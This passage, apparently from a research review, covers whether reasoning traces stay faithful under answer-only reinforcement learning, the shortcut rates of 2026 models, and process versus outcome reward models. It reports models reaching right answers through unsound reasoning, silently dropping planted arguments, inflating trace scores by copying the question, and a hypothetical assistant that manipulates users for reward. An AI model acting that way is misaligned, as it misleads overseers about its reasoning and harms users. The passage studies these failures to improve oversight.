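Causal importance is the extent to which the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it gave originally. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average over every cut-off point:

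causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two probabilities differ and is 0 when they are equal. If a model is as sure of "10" after reading the pens question as it is after writing two lines of arithmetic, the trace scores 0.

Sufficiency measures whether the trace alone is enough to determine an answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. "4 × 3 = 12, then 12 − 2" would pass, while "find the total, then apply the discount" would fail.

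A trace can score high on either measure and still be unsound. B's "4 × 3 = 14, then 14 − 4" also leads a reader to 10, and the model may well have depended on it. A low score is more informative, because it suggests that the trace is too vague to check or that the model didn't need it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on each of 40 puzzle tasks. The causal importance of the model's reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks, and their sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements, the traces were less sufficient after training than before.

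In a geometry task, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross, which a reader could follow to the answer. In a task about rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy rose, but the reasoning traces shrank to restatements of the instructions.

The researchers then trained the model again on the same tasks, but to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the two kinds of training produced similar accuracy, with immediate answering ahead by about five points on average. Where at least one score had ended high, the model that wrote a trace did better by 18 points. This is the strongest evidence that some of the low-scoring traces did not help the model reach its answers, because removing them did not reduce average accuracy.

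The main results come from a 3-billion-parameter model that had never learned to write long reasoning traces before answering. A model that starts with better reasoning might keep it through training. In these experiments, a task's scores before and after training were correlated, and results from the two remedies Yu and colleagues tested also suggest that the starting point matters.

The first remedy was to train the model, before RLVR, to imitate a few traces written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the final answers left out. It was tested on eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero. Without this training, causal importance fell to about 0.05, sufficiency fell below 0.1 and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. With larger sets, accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%. Rewarding only the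 final answer could strengthen a useful way of reasoning once the model produced it often enough.

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds the trace's score for causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a right answer, and the whole response still receives a single number. Training on one score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the improvement persisted in a stricter test that removed such copies.

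*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a reason for caution about rewarding dependence on the trace. A similar reward in that study neither made reasoning more faithful nor increased the dependence it targeted. One explanation is that a policy can learn to depend on having some text in the reasoning slot, regardless of what the text says. Yu and colleagues tested dependence by cutting traces short, which doesn't by itself rule this out. Sufficiency also rose in their study, and this is better evidence that the content mattered because sufficiency depends on what another model can work out from the words.

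*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to detect text written after the model has settled on an answer, and filters the rewards accordingly. The amount of such text fell by 11% to 100% across four domains. Marking steps for correctness would not remove this text, because a step can be correct and still come after the decision.

### Do traces come to show what caused the answer?

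A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. One common test adds a cue to the question, such as a hint towards one option, and checks whether the trace mentions it in cases where the cue changes the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

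Reasoning models do better in that comparison, but answer-only training may not be the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. Chua and Evans also present evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, so part of the gap may exist because this training made the ordinary model less faithful.

Tracking a model through training gives a more direct answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models by RLVR on different kinds of data. At intervals, they planted cues and asked a separate monitor model to judge from the trace alone whether a cue had affected the answer. They scored the monitor by multiplying its success rate on affected answers by its success rate on unaffected ones, so a monitor that gets 80% of the first group and 70% of the second right scores 0.56.

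| Training data | Change in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following precise instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four together | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Most of the improvement came early. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern of initial gains followed by a plateau. Xiong and colleagues also found that better task performance did not reliably make traces more revealing. One of the models averaged 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones.

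The gains may not mean that the model relied more on its trace. Traces became more revealing as the model's attention to the question increased, while attention from the answer back to the trace tended to fall. But attention is an imperfect guide to what a network uses, and a separate test suggested greater reliance on the trace. When the researchers altered a trace's conclusion, the versions of Qwen3-4B with more revealing traces were more likely to change their answer to match. The smaller model showed this less consistently.

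Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a flawed argument at the start of the trace and got a less favourable result. A model passed if the argument influenced what followed and the model either carried the reasoning through to a matching answer or explained why it had changed course. In the MiMo-7B family, the version trained on worked examples passed 60% of the time, and the version further trained with RLVR passed 46%. In the Olmo-3-7B family, the rate fell from 61% to 51%.

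Many failures were silent corrections: the model dropped the planted argument and gave another answer without mentioning the change. An answer-only reward gives no credit for mentioning it. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the MiMo base model barely changed the pass rate (58.7% compared with 59.3%), so the decline may depend on how the two stages of training combine.

Other studies report that reinforcement learning strengthens the connection between trace and answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that the causal link from reasoning to conclusion consistently grew stronger during RLVR training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared how often models needed their written steps. On mathematics, R1-32B needed them much more often than DeepSeek V3.2 (91% versus 4%), as did o4-mini compared with GPT-5.4 (88% versus 9%). The results for Grok and Gemini did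 not fit this pattern. The DeepSeek comparison is also a weak test of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek trained R1-32B to imitate the larger R1's traces.

These findings don't show a general effect. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a review from October, summarises the literature as showing that outcome-based training raises accuracy without making traces faithful or causally important. That summary is too sweeping given the contrary results, but no study here shows that rewarding correct answers reliably makes traces reflect how the model reached them. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful rise in the share of faithful steps under ordinary GRPO, but a sustained rise under its own method, which adds guidance for each step.

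### Shortcuts in the models of 2026

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how leading models reach their answers on difficult science benchmarks. The researchers looked for solutions that skip the step a problem is meant to test and rely instead on guessing, numerical search, an unproved formula or an answer recalled from memory. A panel of three models judged each solution by majority vote, without seeing the reference answer. No model judged its own work.

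The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, and the two higher rates combine strong and weak models. For only the strongest current version in each developer's line of models, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, a smaller rise with difficulty.

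Across the competition and expert-level problems, the eleven models produced these results:

| Model | Right final answers | Share of right answers that used a shortcut | Right answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
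| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Excluding correct answers that used a shortcut changes the models' ranking. GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers overall, but Kimi-K3 has the most without a shortcut, and Gemini moves from fifth to second.

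The panel caught only 61% of the shortcuts that subject experts found in 300 solutions, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. With those error rates, however, misses outnumber false alarms only if the true rate of shortcuts is above about 30%. The error rates evidently vary with the material, since the panel flagged so few solutions to easy problems. Even so, the lower figures in the table could be either too high or too low.

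A shortcut in this sense can also be sound. In one of the study's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size from the number's sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

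Checking each step for errors gives different results from looking for shortcuts. Among solutions with right answers, a step checker found nothing wrong in 14.7% of those that used a shortcut, and it flagged 53% of those that didn't for local mistakes.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts because, when only the final answer is rewarded, guessing and checking always beats giving up. They did not train any models in their study to test this.

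The trends across model versions are mixed. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini Pro. In Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. The developers changed many things between versions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of answer-only rewards.

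### When the task requires the reasoning

The studies look less contradictory if we ask how else the model could have reached the answer. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) is an unusually clear example, because the same kind of training had opposite effects on models of different sizes. A judge model classified 80 responses from each model before and after RLVR. The share of responses that contained no reasoning rose from 27.5% to 96.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model worked step by step in 40% of its responses before training and 97.5% after, and the share of its responses with errors in the derivation fell from 85% to 47.5%.

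The likely explanation is that derivations and shortcuts compete under GRPO, and each model's ability determines which one is reinforced. The larger model could already carry out enough of the derivation to earn reward by attempting it. The smaller model rarely succeeded that way, so it gave up little reward by answering directly.

The same argument explains much of the other evidence. Rewarding only the answer improves reasoning when correct answers depend on it and the model can already do some of it. A 32-billion-parameter model is unlikely to reach a particular AIME answer on a given try without some valid working, so rewarding right answers favours better traces. In the grid puzzles, a small model could improve without writing out the intermediate grids, and its traces lost their content.

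Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a problem will produce sound reasoning. A hard problem prevents easy guesses, but it can also be too hard for the model to derive the answer, leaving it only able to guess. Ren and colleagues found evidence of both when they instructed models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. On competition mathematics, telling models to prove that the answer was necessary raised the share of correct answers reached without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models could evidently do the derivation but had been using shortcuts instead.

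On a harder mix of problems, the strictest instruction cut the overall shortcut rate from 22.3% to 6.9%. Right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Right answers without a shortcut also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost right answers had relied on shortcuts that the models could not replace with derivations.

The shortcut rate was 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a set of difficult physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer matters, because a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a symbolic formula, but they did not test this separately from other differences between the benchmarks.

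Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier still. With four options, a model whose reasoning is unrelated to the problem will pick the right letter about a quarter of the time. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone. They report that it could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, and that the answer check accepted these answers. They did not measure how often this happened.

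## What changes when people mark each step?

A person who reads a trace line by line can reject a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. They trained policies and had people check the traces. OpenAI ran a much larger comparison in 2023, but it trained only reward models and checked only final answers.

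### Grade-school problems, 2022

The DeepMind study used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and a human-written solution to each. The researchers prepared two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. One had five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. The other learned to imitate the human solutions to the whole training set.

They then applied a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. The model writes many attempts, a rule keeps the best ones, the model learns to imitate those, and the cycle repeats. The study compared three rules:

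- **Answer-only:** keep solutions that reach the right answer.
- **ORM:** sample 96 complete solutions and keep the one with the highest ORM score.
- **PRM:** sample 96 candidates for the next step, keep the one with the highest PRM score, and continue from there.

The PRM rule gives step-level credit because it compares each step only with alternatives at the same point. On the pens problem, it would rank "4 × 3 = 12" above "4 × 3 = 14" before either step had led to an answer.

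Annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, and their marks gave the PRM 9,856 step labels to learn from. To focus the annotators on hard cases, the researchers chose problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Because the dataset was small, they started the PRM from the ORM's weights, so it had also learned from final answers.

For testing, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model. To measure trace error, two raters looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system.

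| Start | Reward in training | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Answer-only | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | None | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples | Answer-only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
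| Imitation | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation | Answer-only | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The best-known result comes from comparing the top two rows. Answer-only training and imitation produced nearly the same share of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%), but answer-only training led to much higher trace error. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based feedback because the model copies every step of a human solution. But neither method involved people marking steps, so this contrast is evidence for the value of human solutions.

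Training also explains only part of the fall in trace error from 19.8% to 5.5% when an ORM supplies the reward. The first system chose its solution by vote and the second used an ORM, so the selection method changed too. When both systems used an ORM to choose, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

Human step marks affect only the two PRM rows. For models trained only by imitation, trace error was 3.5% when the PRM selected the solution and 4.4% when the ORM did. When the reward models also supplied the training reward, the order reversed, with 3.8% for the PRM and 3.4% for the ORM. That 0.4-point gap is less than one solution in a sample of 200. The lowest trace error in the study came from imitation plus an ORM, and the step marks gave no measurable advantage over it.

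The researchers write that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, 12.4% at best, but their table shows an exception. The model that imitated human solutions before its answer-only training reached 3.7% when an ORM chose its solutions.

### How far the raters agreed

The ranges in the table show how uncertain these figures are. A solution counts as flawed in the lower number only if both raters found an error, and in the upper number if either did. For the system with the lowest trace error, the lower number is zero because the raters never both found an error in the same solution. The fall from 12.4% to 5.5% also depends on how disagreements between raters are counted. When both raters must find an error, the rate rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%.

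The raters gave the same verdict on 87% of traces, but they would often have agreed by chance because most traces were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the training solutions, where annotators had to locate the first mistake, kappa was 0.915.

Uesato and colleagues think the difference arises because solutions with wrong answers often contain a clear mistake, while flaws in solutions with right answers can be subtle. In one case, a rater rejected a solution because it contained a blank step, though the researchers considered the solution correct. Human marks were therefore least reliable on solutions with right answers, where checking the answer cannot reveal a flaw.

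### Why an ORM can act like a step marker

The ORM was trained on final-answer labels, but on solutions that people had marked, its step predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels (77%).

The pens problem shows how this can happen. C's valid first line has the ORM label "incorrect", but 90% of solutions with the same opening reach 10, so an ORM trained on many of them minimizes its error by predicting 0.9. If that score has to be converted to a label, it becomes "correct", which contradicts the label from C but matches a human marker's. The line "4 × 3 = 14" leads to the right answer a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.25, which becomes "incorrect".

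Averaging over many solutions turns labels for final answers into estimates of each step's value, which in grade-school arithmetic is closely tied to whether the step is correct. Uesato and colleagues add that recognising a valid step may be easier for a model than working out the whole answer internally and comparing. The choice of problems probably widened the gap between 85% and 77%. The two kinds of label differ on solutions that start well and then fail, and hard problems produce many of those.

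The researchers warn against expecting the same result outside mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the right answer less likely. In other tasks, an undesirable step can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting more satisfaction. An ORM would then learn to score the manipulation highly.

### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues moved to the MATH dataset, which is much harder than GSM8K, and to models built on GPT-4. They also had people mark about 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560.

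In each of ten rounds, they looked for solutions for the annotators to mark that their latest PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step. They retrained the PRM after each round. In the finished dataset, PRM800K, only 14% of solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the marked steps are correct. The annotators therefore saw few false positives like response B.

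After the last token of each step in a solution, the PRM predicts whether the step's label is positive, negative or neutral. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct estimates the chance that they all are. The best version counted neutral steps as correct. The product slightly favours short solutions: ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while thirty give 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead removes this bias, but it worked slightly less well (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2%).

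To get those figures, the researchers had a fixed model, the generator, write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM chose one solution per problem, and a program checked the final answer. An ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. One problem, which the researchers picked to show the PRM at its best, was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solves it about once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first among the 1,860.

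Some MATH problems had probably appeared in the models' training text, so Lightman and colleagues also tested the methods on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question. Across about 230 questions, the PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM scored highest in every subject. On the calculus exam, the ORM scored lower than majority voting (68.9% against 80.0%).

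### Separating the reader from the step marks

The large PRM and ORM had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as big and came from random sampling, so it is hard to say how much of the PRM's lead came from the step marks. To find out, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM stood in for human annotators. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label, which would treat two of the pens responses like this:

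| Kind of label | Response B (right answer, wrong steps) | Response C (slip in the last step) |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the final answer | correct | incorrect |
| The large PRM reads the steps and gives one verdict | incorrect | incorrect |
| The large PRM labels steps up to the first error | step 1 incorrect | step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect |

The one-verdict labels produced noticeably better reward models than the answer check, and step labels did better still at every amount of training data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Switching from the answer check to a single verdict changes what the grader inspects, and switching to step labels then applies the grade to each step instead of the whole solution. Few experiments separate these two changes, and both mattered here. The second comparison is cleaner evidence for marking steps, because the same grader supplied both kinds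 of label.

The experiment may also explain why the 2022 study found so little benefit. The trend in the experiment's results suggests that a few step marks work about as well as many final-answer labels, and that step marks do better only when there are many of them. Choosing which solutions to mark reduced the number of marks needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.6.

Two limits apply to all of these results. Lightman and colleagues counted a choice as successful if its final answer was right, so their results include no measure comparable to trace error. The solutions the PRM chose may well have had sounder reasoning, but the 78.2% figure does not measure that. The generator also never learned from the PRM's scores, so selecting the best of 1,860 solutions did not change the mixture of solutions it writes.

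### Laboratory protocols

Nobody knows whether a new laboratory protocol works until someone runs it, so it is useful to spot bad steps beforehand. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM to find such steps in biological protocols of up to seven steps. They had language models introduce errors into existing protocols. For example, a genome-assembly step that should align sequencing reads with a draft genome instead aligns the draft with itself. Two people with biological expertise independently reviewed every protocol the team had collected itself, but protocols from an existing dataset got no further human review.

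The main measure is average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the steps with real errors as more suspicious than the others. A random ranking would score about 11%, the share of test steps that contain an error. BioPRM scored 84.17%. VersaPRM, built for a range of subjects, scored 35.09%, and a medical PRM adapted to the task scored 20.41%.

Most of that gap probably arose because BioPRM had trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test, and the others had not. A better test of step labels is the comparison with an ORM trained to judge whole protocols. On that task, BioPRM scored 93.51% and the ORM 91.83%, a small difference that comes from one training run. BioPRM's practical advantage over the ORM is that it also shows a scientist which line to fix.

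BioPRM did less well on errors in which a step needed a material or condition that was not available at that point, correctly identifying only 49% of them.

### Medical reasoning and clinical notes

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for medical questions. One of its traces contains an invented blood test result that carries through later steps. The trace still reaches the right diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma, so an answer check would accept it. The team's PRM located the first error exactly in 89.0% of flawed traces and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of sound ones.

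Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material, and the researchers trained PRMs with and without that review to measure its effect. The review raised the share of wrong steps that the PRM caught from 70.1% to 76.7% and cut false alarms on sound traces from 5.6% to 2.1%. This is unusually direct evidence that expert marking improves a PRM, although the team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it.

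The PRM detected 97.5% of steps with a wrong quantity, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Omissions were hard to detect, as they were in the protocols. Skill at mathematics did not carry over well, since the best mathematical PRM detected only 31.7% of the clinical errors.

Although the medical PRM found errors this well, it was not good at choosing answers on its own. Zheng and colleagues tested it on two sets of exam questions, with 64 traces per question from each of three models. When it picked the answer alone, it did worse than majority voting in five of the six combinations of model and question set. Using its scores only to weight the votes raised accuracy in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 points.

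False positives are one likely reason. A PRM that rejects the teratoma trace is right about the reasoning, but it is marked wrong if the test counts only diagnoses. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, using mathematics solutions whose steps people had labeled. About 15% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the correct answer. PRMs were particularly bad at predicting whether the final answers of these solutions were correct, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones.

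The convention of stopping at the first error contributes to this because it gives no credit when a model later corrects its mistake, as reasoning models often do. Longer traces also give the PRM more chances to misjudge a step. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 40% of sound ten-step traces and 92% of sound fifty-step traces.

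The quality of the marks also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained reward models on the human marks in PRM800K, the PRM beat the ORM at choosing solutions, as it had in 2023. When they used 14 subjects and step labels written by a language model, an ORM of the same type did as well as the PRM. Both the subject and the source of the labels changed, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects. But deliberately flipping some of the labels in PRM800K made the PRM much worse, which suggests that part of its earlier lead depended on careful human marking.

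Clinical notes have no final answer. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score notes that a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations. Physicians helped define the steps and the kinds of error, and another language model produced the errors. The researchers then used the trained model in two ways, multiplying its step scores or taking only its final score for the whole note.

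Multiplying the step scores and using a single score for the whole note both picked the error-free note 98.8% of the time. When choosing which of three notes physicians preferred, multiplying the step scores was right in 56.2% of cases and the single score in 51.2%. That is a difference of four cases out of 80, and the researchers reported the version of the model on which the step method had done best. Training on step labels made a larger difference. A model trained without them also gave one score per note but did much worse. The step labels helped mainly by teaching the model what to look for, and it kept most of that benefit when it gave a single score.

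### What a policy learns from step marks

A PRM that finds errors well could still be poor for training, since the policy changes in response to its scores. The 2022 study is the only one of these that trained a policy with a PRM built on human marks, and most of its figures describe the policy together with a selector. For the imitation-trained model, trace error was 3.5% when the PRM was used only to select solutions and 3.8% when it was also used to train the policy. Training on step scores therefore did not visibly improve the reasoning beyond what selection had achieved.

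Uesato and colleagues also measured final answers without a reward model to choose among them. These figures are closer to what the policy itself had learned:

| Training after imitation | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, vote of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Answer-only | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% |

On a single attempt, step scores did barely better than answer-only rewards and worse than the ORM. With voting, they matched the ORM. Another part of the study, in which the researchers chose solutions one step at a time during testing, may help explain the weak single-attempt result. The model sometimes reached a point where all 96 candidates made the same mistake, so picking the best one didn't help. Sampling complete solutions gave more variety, because small early differences led to different continuations.

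*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from medicine. It introduces MRPO, which uses step scores to adjust the advantages within each response. MRPO beat ordinary GRPO in most configurations, with several different models supplying the scores. Scores from GPT-5-mini gave the best average results, which the researchers attribute to its ability to identify invalid steps. Better marking thus seems to produce a better policy, but the marks came from models. None of these studies tested how a policy would change if it trained on hundreds of thousands of human marks.

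Having people mark each step might also discourage a model from manipulating them, whether or not it makes the model more accurate. Uesato and colleagues consider an assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction over many conversations. It could earn more reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, regardless of what follows, the assistant earns nothing extra for influencing later judgements. This protection weakens if the person marking a step is really predicting how things will turn out. The study could not test the argument because grade-school arithmetic offers no opportunity for such manipulation.

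Marking steps also requires people who understand the work. The same researchers point out that in chip design, a developer can reward a layout for its measured power use and area. Judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge, and the method works only where people have that knowledge.

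## Can credit for steps be worked out from final answers alone?

A developer with an answer key and enough computing power can score every step without expert markers. *Math-Shepherd* did this in 2023, and many later PRMs were trained on labels made the same way. These labels take the same form as a marker's, but they measure a step's value, which often differs from its correctness on hard problems.

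### Counting right answers after each step

Researchers call the method Monte Carlo estimation, a general name for estimating by random sampling. After each step, a model called the completer writes several rollouts, and a program counts how many reach the answer in the key.

Suppose three of eight rollouts succeed. A soft label is the proportion that succeed, here 0.375. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does, so here it is 1.

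A ten-step response requires 80 rollouts at eight per step. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used about 500,000 questions, with six to eight responses each. They discarded all steps after the first one labeled 0, since the validity of later steps no longer mattered.

They also tested stricter hard labels, which required up to seven successes out of eight. The PRMs got worse as the requirement rose, so requiring a single success worked best, though that rule is still crude. If "4 × 3 = 14" leads to the right answer a quarter of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the wrong step is labelled correct. On a hard problem, a completer might succeed only 5% of the time after a valid step. There is then a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the valid step gets a 0.

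With 32 rollouts, the valid step would get a 0 only 19% of the time, but the wrong one would almost always pass. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, because with unlimited sampling they would converge to 0.25 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the valid one.

### Rescued errors and failed continuations

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human marks in PRM800K. Across the seven completers they tried, the labels matched the human marks between 61% and 66.5% of the time. Agreement did not always rise with the completer's size. It was 65.5% with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters and 63.1% with a general-purpose model of 32 billion.

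A wrong step gets credit when the completer repairs it, and a valid step gets blamed when the completer makes a mistake later. Replacing a weak completer with a strong one reduces unfair blame but lets more wrong steps get credit.

Xie and colleagues handled the rescues by having a language model read the successful rollouts. A rollout counted as a failure for a step if a later line revised or contradicted that step. This raised agreement with the human marks from 61% to 71%, using a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose completer and a 14-billion-parameter judge. However, the labels depend on a model's reading of the reasoning, not on final answers alone.

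### Locating the first error

ProcessBench is a public test in which a model must either identify the first wrong step in a solution or accept the whole solution. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. A model that accepts everything scores 0, because it finds no errors.

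Zhang and colleagues used it to compare PRMs that had learned from different labels:

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model judging each step | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
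| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same responses and differ only in their labels. The human labels covered different solutions, so their better results could have more than one cause. But they produced those results with the least data, and they also gave the best results on the two harder collections, even though they covered only MATH problems.

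Rollout labels did best on GSM8K, where a wrong step usually means a wrong answer. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the team's own rollout labels found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first error in 29.8% and accepted 86.3%. If many valid steps on hard problems had been labeled 0 in training, one would expect the rollout-trained PRM to reject many sound solutions, as it did.

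Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a response only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this filtered data did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. When they applied the filter to a larger set, a 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5.

Xie and colleagues also improved their PRM. Plain rollout labels gave an average F1 of 30.4, and discounting rescued errors raised it to 44.3. They then used the PRM to revise labels that conflicted strongly with its predictions and retrained it, which raised the score to 57.4.

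### How a PRM turns back into an ORM

Most developers had judged PRMs as Lightman and colleagues did, by whether the response a PRM picks has the right final answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight responses to choose from, the three PRMs ranked in the reverse of their order at finding errors. The PRM trained on their own rollout labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, the one trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. These differences are small, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%, but a developer who relied on this test would have kept the PRM that was worst at finding errors.

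False positives explain much of the reversal, as they probably did for the medical PRM. ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 1.2% of them, the PRM trained on human labels in 28.2%, and the one trained on filtered labels in 56.0%.

Several published PRMs had also shifted from scoring the steps towards scoring the answer. When a developer multiplies step scores or takes the lowest, the lowest score largely decides which response is chosen. In four of the PRMs Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so in those cases the PRM acted much like an ORM. Zhang and colleagues blame the tuning of PRMs on answer selection.

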